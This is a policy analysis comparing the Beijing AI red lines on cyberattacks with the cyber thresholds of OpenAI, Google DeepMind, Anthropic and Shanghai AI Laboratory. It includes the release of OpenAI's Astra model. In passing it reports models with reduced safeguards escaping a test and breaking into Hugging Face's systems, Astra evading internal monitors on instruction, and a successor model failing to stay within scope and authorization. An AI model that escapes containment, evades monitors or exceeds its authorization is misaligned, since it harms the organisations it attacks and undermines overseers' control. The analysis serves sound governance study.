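The Critical level is for threats with no ready precedent, and a model reaches it if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools, "without human intervention", to find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many hardened critical systems in real use and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels". The second is to devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

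The first condition requires only working exploits, not an attack. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed the trivial ones, so it probably means "up to the most severe". The condition sets no number for "many". OpenAI seems to use "critical systems" to cover more than infrastructure such as power stations. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained why the company rated its model Astra Critical, drew its expert evidence from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

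The same document restates the definition almost unchanged, but it also gives a looser paraphrase for general readers, in which the model finds and exploits flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that a person guided at every fifth step would fit the paraphrase, but that guidance would surely count as "human intervention" under the definition. OpenAI probably meant only to simplify, but an outsider checking the rating would need to know which version the examiners applied.

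Under the second condition, a person may set the goal, but the strategy has to be new. OpenAI's examples include new zero-days and new methods of command and control (the channel through which attackers direct the computers they have taken over). It says that new operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. They are harder to defend against, since defenders prepare mostly for what they have seen before, but a company loses just as much money to an old method that works. Novelty is also hard to establish, because the examiner has to compare the attack with everything attackers have already done, including what they have kept secret.

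The closest match to the Beijing line in OpenAI's framework is Long-range Autonomy, which is outside the cyber category. OpenAI studies whether a model can carry out a long series of actions that amounts to a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", including deceiving people where the attack requires it. But Long-range Autonomy is a research category, like nuclear weapons, so it has no High or Critical level of its own.

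Both cyber levels may change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definition of Critical.

### Google DeepMind's single level

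A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level 1 if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind describes the whole cyber domain as risks of models "assisting" in the development, preparation or execution of an attack, so this threshold is mainly about the help a model gives. The baseline is again a world without generative AI. Unlike in its weapons threshold, the company does not specify who receives the help, so a model could reach this level by helping either a teenager or a state's professional hackers.

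The word "sufficient" adds little, because the uplift is sufficient when the additional harm is severe. Applying the threshold therefore depends on an estimate of harm. Costly cyberattacks happen every year, so an examiner can work with numbers of attacks, whereas the weapons thresholds require guesses about very rare events. If *n*₀ is the yearly number of high-impact attacks without generative AI, *n*₁ the number with the model, and *L* the average loss, the additional expected harm is (*n*₁ − *n*₀) × *L*. If attacks rose from 40 to 60 a year and the average loss was 200 million dollars, the additional harm would be 4 billion dollars a year. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, but this would be far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition.

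A model that attacked someone on its own initiative would probably not reach this level, however much damage it did. Google DeepMind lists cyber under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and in this case no threat actor is using the model. It has a separate level for models that could escape human control through stealth, but that level does not depend on the victim's losses.

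Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was closer to the scientists' wording. It had one level for models that could help amateurs and another for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The current version has no equivalent of the second level. It also has a lower Tracked Capability Level for weapons but not for cyber, although the company says it may add more Tracked Capability Levels later.

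### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers or other important institutions. A cyberattack could be a means of sabotage, but the threshold covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, which an ordinary ransom attack would not do.

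Cyberattacks have never had a full threshold in Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic mentioned them only in a tentative sketch of what a later, more dangerous level might look like. In October 2024 it added "cyber operations" to a list of capabilities that needed investigation, where the entry remained in the May 2025 version. The entry covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic planned to consult experts and to consider giving different users different levels of access. It did not set a threshold because stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary by the time models had this ability, for example if defenders could use it too.

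Anthropic removed the entry in its February 2026 rewrite, and the policy's changelog does not mention the removal. Anthropic explains the current policy's scope only in general terms, saying that it wants to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and leave other obligations to separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, was written for California's SB 53 and does cover cyber offence. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under the new policy, similarly focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

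This fits Anthropic's high bar for catastrophe, since most cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths, but it fits less well with how the company treats its own models. In its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and said it had released the first of them only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card* describes safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks in the public version. Anthropic therefore acts as if there were a cyber threshold, although its policy does not define one.

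Anthropic assesses cyber risk mainly model by model. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, lists tests of cybersecurity skills separately from those for the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company's Risk Reports go further than system cards because they also assess the overall level of risk. Omitting cyber risk from these reports therefore matters. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber capability had no chapter and no rating in that month's report, even though it was the biggest driver of change in the document.

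Anthropic's safeguards may well be as strict as those of a company that has a threshold. But Anthropic did not name a level of ability in advance, so outsiders have no such level to compare the safeguards with.

### Autonomy, targets, novelty and harm

| Line or threshold | Who carries out the attack | Target | Must the attack be new? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing cyberattack red line | The AI system | Any | No | Serious financial losses or equivalent, no figure |
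| OpenAI, High | The model, or people with its help | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | No | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | Nobody; working exploits are enough | Many hardened critical systems | The flaws must be unknown | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | The model, once it has a goal | Hardened | Yes | None in the definition |
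| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | People with the model's help | Any, if the impact is high | No | Severe, no figure |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | | |

For the most part, the Beijing red line is stricter than the developers' thresholds on harm and narrower on the kind of attack. One costly attack is enough to cross it, while Google DeepMind requires additional harm at severe scale, and OpenAI chose its levels with far greater harm in mind. The red line does not cover help to a human attacker, however valuable.

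The comparison with OpenAI needs care because its definitions describe abilities and don't specify an amount of harm. In practice, the red line and OpenAI's thresholds differ more in which targets a model must be able to attack. A model that meets the second condition for Critical could almost certainly cause serious losses, because a system that can defeat strong defences can defeat weak ones too. So could a model that reaches High by automating whole operations. Either model would therefore cross the Beijing line before OpenAI's threshold, or at the same time. But a model that could steal only from the many organisations with poor security would also cross the red line, while OpenAI might still rate it below High.

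Google DeepMind's threshold has no such fixed relation to the red line. A model might greatly help human experts but fail to carry out a complete attack, or it might carry out small attacks by itself but add little to what experts can already do.

### Four attacks

The table applies the definitions to four invented cases. Anthropic is left out because it has no cyber threshold, and would have to rely on its other tests and rules.

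| Case | Beijing line | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model holds a poorly defended firm to ransom by itself | Crossed | Likely if it can repeat the attack widely | No | Only if many such attacks add up to severe harm |
| A model helps an expert find a zero-day | Not crossed | Plausible | No | Yes, if the added harm is severe |
| A model exploits a hardened browser by itself in a laboratory | Probably crossed | Probably | Evidence for it, but not enough alone | Depends on what it adds for attackers |
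| A model commits thousands of small frauds by itself | Unclear | Plausible | No | Probably not |

In the first case, the firm has not updated its software for two years. The model breaks in, locks the firm's files and demands payment, and the firm loses three million dollars, a serious loss for most small firms. The firm is not "reasonably hardened", in OpenAI's phrase, but the flaws in its old software could still be "operationally relevant". A model that can do this to one outdated firm can probably do it to thousands, which is the kind of scaling that OpenAI's High threshold is about. The number of attacks also matters most for Google DeepMind, and a thousand attacks like this a year would cost three billion dollars.

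The expert in the second case works for a criminal group. She normally needs ten weeks to find a zero-day in a widely used program, but with the model's hints she needs two, so in a 50-week working year she finds 25 instead of five. She then writes the exploits and runs the attacks herself. Even if the attacks cost their victims a billion dollars, the model does not cross the Beijing line by helping her, though a tester would want to know whether it could have carried them out without her. Google DeepMind's definition fits this case best. Under OpenAI's framework, the model has relieved a bottleneck without automating the work, so the rating would depend on how broadly the examiner reads the word "including". The scientists' wording seems too narrow here, because the victims lose the same amount whether a person or a model runs the attack.

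Nobody is harmed in the laboratory case, since the testers report the flaw to the browser's maker, who repairs it. The model could still cross the Beijing line, which concerns ability rather than harm. But an exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker must also get somebody to open a malicious page, then use the access to make money or do damage. A regulator would have to test those steps as well, or assume that a model this capable could manage them. OpenAI's first condition for Critical doesn't require those steps, but it refers to "many" systems, so the company would need evidence from more than one browser. Google DeepMind would have to ask how much the model adds to what attackers could do without generative AI.

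For the frauds, suppose the model writes to people in the name of their bank and tricks 20,000 of them out of 400 dollars each. The total is eight million dollars, but few victims suffer a serious loss. The signers wrote "cyberattacks" in the plural, which perhaps allows a regulator to add the losses together. But the regulator would first have to decide whether this is a cyberattack at all, since the model deceives people and does not break into any computer. OpenAI would face the same question about "cyber operations". If the frauds count, High fits quite well, because the time it took to write to each victim used to limit such frauds. At Google DeepMind, the frauds would probably fall short of both "high impact" and severe harm, and the company has no lower cyber level that would cover them.

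## What must happen when a model reaches a red line or a threshold?

The Beijing red lines are prohibitions, while a developer's framework lets the company sell a model that has reached a capability threshold once its leaders judge the safeguards good enough. This difference would remain even if the scientists and companies agreed on every definition.

OpenAI provided the clearest example in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

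### Two readings of the Beijing text

The size of the gap depends on whether the signers meant the red line to apply to a model's raw abilities or to the finished product, including its refusal training, filters and access limits. Suppose a model could carry out a damaging cyberattack but its safeguards reliably stopped it. It would cross the red line if a regulator judged it with those safeguards switched off, but not if the regulator judged the finished product.

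Much of the wording favours the capability reading. The cyberattack line covers what a system is "able to" do. IDAIS also wanted to keep "developed or deployed systems" from breaching the lines, and called for trade conditions that would prevent both the development and the deployment of systems that breach them. A system could hardly breach a line during development if the lines applied only to finished products. The signers made an exception for human approval in the line on self-replication, but made none in the lines on weapons and cyberattacks.

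The product reading also has some support. Under the weapons line, a model that refuses to help may not increase anyone's abilities. In the line on deception, the signers worried that a system might mislead people about its "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines. There would be little reason to mention likelihood if having the capability already meant crossing. The signers also asked developers to show that the lines "will not be crossed", through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer could try to do that by showing either that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards hold.

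The capability reading fits the cyberattack line better, while the weapons line could be read either way. In practice, the words "developed or deployed" narrow the difference between the two readings. To find out what a model can do, developers often test a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, as OpenAI did for some of Astra's biology tests. That version is also a developed system, so a company that builds a safe product may have an unsafe one in its laboratory. A company could reply that the laboratory's locks and network controls are safeguards too, but these can fail, as OpenAI found when models with reduced safeguards escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

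A regulator who adopted the product reading would also have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). The real chance is lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring. The regulator would therefore need an estimate for the whole product, and a new one whenever the company changed a filter.

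### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI requires strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. Before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own.

OpenAI can argue that it has dealt with malicious users by showing that they cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. For each release, staff choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what level it must reach. The framework sets no pass mark in advance. Together, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear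 how much assurance would be enough, and the framework does not say.

OpenAI makes the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may ask outside experts for evidence or opinions, but they have no vote.

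When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest any of the three developers comes to a red line, because it applies to building a model and not only to selling it. But OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, so the halt could be long or very short. The framework has an appendix on the High standard but none on the Critical standard.

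OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a different rule. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. This resembles the product reading of the Beijing text. To apply the rule, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it dropped in 2025 as "flawed". A low score on such a test may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough to get past the model's refusals, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the product reading to the red lines.

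OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is more permissive. It does not require a halt at tier 3, the equivalent of Critical, and OpenAI may continue to develop the model and use it internally if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it applies both documents together, so the halt remains company policy. But the mitigation rules in the newer framework, which OpenAI presents to regulators, do not include the halt.

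### Google DeepMind's safety case and risk decision

Google DeepMind's framework relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company's staff prepare a safety case before release, and an internal governance body decides whether it is adequate. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its risk assessment ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so crossing one does not always bring large immediate changes.

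If a model without safeguards would add 4 billion dollars a year in damage from cyberattacks, and its safeguards would prevent 95 per cent of that, it would still add 200 million dollars a year. Somebody has to decide whether the model's benefits justify this damage. Google DeepMind does not say how much remaining harm it would accept. If the Beijing line is read as prohibiting the capability itself, nobody would weigh the benefits against the remaining harm, because safeguards could not make up for the capability.

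### Anthropic's change from promises to plans and reports

Anthropic once had a commitment much closer to a prohibition. It promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic withdrew that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The rewritten policy sets out the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

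Anthropic also began to publish its Risk Reports every few months, covering both the dangers of its models and its protections. A Risk Report can be more informative than a statement of whether a model has reached a threshold, but it commits the company to less. Under the old promise, an outsider could in principle point to a training run and say that Anthropic should have stopped it. An outsider can now more easily accuse the company of explaining itself badly than of breaking a promise.

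Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The argument is plausible if a pause would give the lead to a more reckless developer. But nearly every company at the frontier considers itself more careful than its rivals, so nearly all of them could use the argument to keep going. Anthropic still kept a weaker form of the promise in the February version, saying it would delay development if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

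### Clauses about what competitors release

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it made this exception part of the policy's basic structure.

OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. It may lower the safeguards it requires if it "rigorously confirm[s]" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

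The condition about overall risk is hard to apply because two models that both count as High might differ greatly in capability. Suppose a rival offers everyone an unprotected model with which criminals succeed in 10 per cent of attempted break-ins, and OpenAI has a model with which they would succeed in 40 per cent. If OpenAI removed its safeguards because the rival had none, a criminal who switched to OpenAI's model would succeed four times as often. OpenAI would add little risk only if the two models were about equally capable. The last condition also guarantees little protection, because a developer can do very little and still be more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

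Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the special clause. In every ordinary release decision, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose publicly how much this influenced the result.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that some measures lose much of their value unless other developers also take them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. This makes the most sense for security, because a company that guards its model weights does little to protect the world if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer.

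The Beijing signers put no such clause in their red lines. They wanted countries to have access to global markets only if their national rules met a shared standard, with an international audit to check those rules. A country that let its companies cross the lines would lose customers abroad. This addresses the same worry about competition, but only if governments agree to it.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

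OpenAI's announcements allow an outsider to follow its decision on Astra almost day by day.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment or decision | Paused and resumed work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has reached Critical | It pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads are still on hold |
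| 28 August | It considers its new requirements for the large run to be in place | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities | |

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI said that by 18 August some of Astra's training and tests met the requirements and were going ahead. The company was moving safety research to the new environments first.

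OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI's later account links it to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the Critical assessment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the new measures as a response to both developments, while OpenAI stressed that they were part of a broader tightening of standards. The larger runs that OpenAI held back until 28 August were for future versions of Astra, so the company restarted work on Astra's successors four days before it formally rated Astra Critical.

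OpenAI has some grounds for saying it complied with the halt clause. The clause applies when a model reaches Critical, and until 1 September the company had said only that it could not rule this out. The clause also requires OpenAI to have "specified" a standard, not to have published it. During August the company had written new requirements for training and testing, and it may well have regarded them as that standard.

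Some evidence supports a less generous reading. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. Under that approach, the halt would have begun on 7 August, and the work that continued would have needed a Critical standard by then. On 18 August the company wrote that it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the incident and had only started to implement them. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it released Astra under the 2025 version.

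OpenAI seems not to have published a standard for Critical models. The closest it came was a set of rules published on 18 August. Work that runs untrusted code needs stronger isolation, and a single break-in should not be enough to give access to the internet. If a monitor raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules are specific enough for an auditor to check, but OpenAI presented them as its current practice, not as conditions that every Critical model must meet. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

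OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises an internal report that the company's leaders used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold a filter's weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the performance the filter had to reach. OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its halt clause, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

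The restrictions on access made a large difference. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend this through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Under its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92 per cent. The model's ability was the same in both cases, so a regulator using the capability reading would ignore the difference, while one using the product reading would treat these as two systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

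One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning that its models write out before they act, had become weaker since the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to do so. The company gave more weight to tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may have been the right judgement, but the framework has no rule for weighing better behaviour against weaker monitoring. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, largely accepted the Critical rating but considered several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment unjustified.

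The Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a company may cross a threshold when it has good reasons, the threshold restrains it very little unless those reasons are public.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided at the end of September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quoted the company as saying the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization". So the company's internal review can end in a refusal to release a model, and the stated reason was the model's conduct, not a new level of dangerous ability. By November,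 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, with containment during research, alignment tests before internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### The case for absolute lines

An absolute line is attractive mainly because it leaves a regulator with less to decide. Once a test shows that a model can do the forbidden thing, the model is banned. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the regulator would also have to assess the refusals, filters, monitors and access rules, and decide how much remaining risk to accept. Most outsiders could not do this from a public summary.

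However, a clear consequence does not make it clear when a model has crossed the line. Because "substantially" and "serious" are undefined, much of the discretion developers have in judging safeguards would move to judging the model's ability. A prohibition also gives a developer a strong reason to find that its model falls just short. When OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, it accepted delays to its research. If OpenAI had stood to lose Astra permanently, its staff would have been under much more pressure to rate the model High. A prohibition would therefore need examiners who don't work for the developer. The signers asked developers to prove their case but did not say who would judge the proof.

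Supporters of absolute lines can also point to how companies behave when a limit gets close. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Axios noted that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as its models were approaching or reaching the levels it had imagined years earlier. A company isn't really bound by limits it can revise whenever its models get close to them. Under an international rule, it could not grant itself an exception.

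The companies can reply that some revisions reflect what they have learned. In 2023, nobody knew much about monitoring a model like Astra, and a rule that ignored later improvements in monitoring would be needlessly crude. States can also release themselves from treaty obligations, since both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions let them withdraw after giving notice. But a state has to withdraw openly and explain itself to other governments, which is harder than publishing a new version of a company policy.

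### The case for conditional lines

The strongest argument for letting a model cross a line under conditions is that the same capabilities can help defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers have widespread access to the same capabilities. If the Beijing line bans the capability itself, it would deny defenders that advantage, and attackers might later get a model with the same abilities from a developer who ignored the rule.

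Defenders need access to the model, but the general public does not. A company could give it to organisations that maintain important software and delay any wider release until they had repaired the worst flaws in that software. OpenAI did restrict the strongest functions, but it also put the same underlying model into a general product, with safeguards that determined people will keep trying to defeat. Defenders' needs justify the restricted programme much better than the general release.

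This argument is also weaker for biological weapons. When a defender finds a software flaw, the maker can send a fix to every user within days. Nothing equivalent exists for a new pathogen, and OpenAI itself writes that society would have few safeguards against one. A model that understood such pathogens very well might help researchers with vaccines, but a single failure could kill millions of people before the vaccine was ready. An absolute line is therefore easier to defend for new biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

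The companies' remaining argument is that rivals will not stop. If one careful developer gives up a capability and five others build it, the danger exists anyway, and one fewer careful developer is working on protections. Anthropic made this argument in February, and it is a serious objection to a company halting alone. It is much weaker against the scientists' proposal, a rule for every developer backed by governments that could close their markets. Until governments adopt such a rule, however, a company that follows the red lines does so alone, and the objection applies in full.

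## How have Chinese laboratories turned red lines into thresholds?

In July 2025, two Chinese organisations, the nonprofit research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which combines red lines with thresholds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" gives early warning that a model is getting close to one. A developer whose model crosses a red line is supposed to stop, but may continue after reducing the risk enough. This makes the framework's red line more like OpenAI's Critical level than like the Beijing prohibition. It comes closest to a real prohibition for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

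*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework as an example for other developers to adopt. The framework is therefore a proposal to a whole industry, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a policy for their own models.

### Where the two colours came from

Before the framework existed, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* as a threshold to signal that a system's capabilities were approaching a dangerous level. (The 45 degrees stand for the idea that safety should grow as fast as capability.) A model would need only basic testing below the line and more rigorous assurance above it. Yang and colleagues presented the idea as a complement and extension to policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the yellow-line half of the framework has an acknowledged Western source.

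The link to the Beijing meeting is harder to establish. Shanghai AI Laboratory did not cite the Beijing statement when it explained its red lines in its first evaluation report. Nor did Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.ai. However, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), signed the Beijing statement, and three people from the company contributed to the companion document.

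### From threat to zone

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) explained the method, which the laboratory was applying for the first time. The examiners start with an unacceptable outcome, which is the red line. They then work out how it could happen and describe concrete threat scenarios, which are the yellow lines. Each scenario combines a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability.

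Tse and colleagues define the deployment environment as the setting in which people use the model, including who the users are, which rules apply and what oversight exists. They define the threat source as whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a human error or a fault in the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the scenario possible when the model has no additional safeguards. Examiners pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, which do most to determine whether the harm can happen.

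The result is a zone, which determines what the developer should do.

| Zone | Any frontier model (2025) | Open-weight model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Restricted or staged release |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated | Suspend or postpone release until a re-evaluation |

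Suppose the outcome to prevent is a wave of ransom attacks on hospitals, and a model can break into computers that run outdated software. If the developer offers it only through an online service, checks who its customers are and blocks suspicious requests, a criminal gang would find the model hard to use, so examiners might place it in the yellow zone. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the gang can train away the refusals and run the model unobserved, so the same model might belong in the red zone.

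The Chinese method classifies a model partly by the setting in which it is used. Neither the Western thresholds nor, on its more likely reading, the Beijing red line on cyberattacks does this, because both depend on the model's ability, which is the same in any setting. Including the setting is realistic because harm depends on it, but an outsider who reads only that a model is "yellow" cannot tell whether the model is weak or well guarded.

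### The Chinese lines beside the Beijing wording

One of the biological red lines in the 2025 framework is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is broader than the Beijing wording in two ways. First, "acquiring" seems to cover a novice who obtains a known agent, while it is unclear whether the scientists' word "design" does. Second, the framework covers harmful agents in general, not only weapons of mass destruction, so it could include an agent that makes a few people ill.

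The phrase also omits the scientists' word "substantially". Search engines and almost all chatbots lower barriers to biological knowledge a little. If such small reductions counted, most of the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 would have crossed the line, yet the laboratory placed none in the red zone. Its examiners must therefore have had some minimum in mind that the phrase does not state.

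The framework's second version, from July 2026, specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, according to Tse and colleagues. It specifies none for nuclear or radiological weapons. In this respect it is narrower than the Beijing red line and close to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The laboratory's evaluation defines an autonomous cyber attack as one in which the model progresses by itself from analysing a vulnerability to producing a "functional exploit". The Beijing red line requires an attack that causes serious losses, so a model could pass this test without showing that it could cause such losses. The definition resembles OpenAI's first condition for Critical, but does not require the targets to be many, critical and hardened.

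The laboratory's second edition also covers help to human attackers, which the Beijing signers left out of their cyberattack red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "uplift" risk, in which a model assists a person, from "autonomy" risk, in which it carries out the whole attack. The paper cites Google for the distinction.

### Eighteen models in July 2025

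The first evaluation covered 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory found none of the 18 in the red zone.

| Test | What the model has to do | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Get into a server and find a hidden piece of text | Below the yellow line | Failed on long or complex tasks |
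| Autonomous cyber attack | Go from a vulnerability to a working exploit | Below the yellow line | Expanded to 32 test environments |
| Biological protocols | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Yellow zone not ruled out for the area as a whole | Not updated |
| Biological knowledge | Answer questions on hazardous biology, or refuse | As above | Not updated |
| Chemical knowledge | Answer questions on hazardous chemistry, or refuse | As above | Not updated |

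The laboratory reported that no model had crossed the yellow line in cyber offence, although newer models tended to have lower safety scores. For biological and chemical risk, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It rated the protocol test at the same level of risk as the two cyber tests, and it rated the two knowledge tests one step higher. It would have needed detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more.

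OpenAI paused some of its own work when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory could do nothing similar, because other organisations had built all 18 models it rated and most were already free to download. Its independence made its ratings more credible than a developer's own, but placing a model in a zone has little effect when the laboratory cannot make anyone act on the result.

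The knowledge tests also combined what a model knew about hazardous biology or chemistry with how readily it refused to share it, though a regulator would want to measure these separately. A model could therefore look safe because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. The difference matters for the 13 open models because users can remove refusals more easily than they can add missing knowledge.

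### More cyber tests in February 2026

The second edition, version 1.5, covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and models from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI. AI45Lab describes it as an incremental update on the project's page, *F1.5*. Liu and colleagues updated five areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. They still listed the three biological and chemical tests but did not update them.

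This gap is unfortunate because the laboratory was least sure about biology and chemistry in 2025, and the models it tested then, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are far behind those of late 2026. The 2025 result is therefore almost no help in judging whether a current model has crossed the biological red line.

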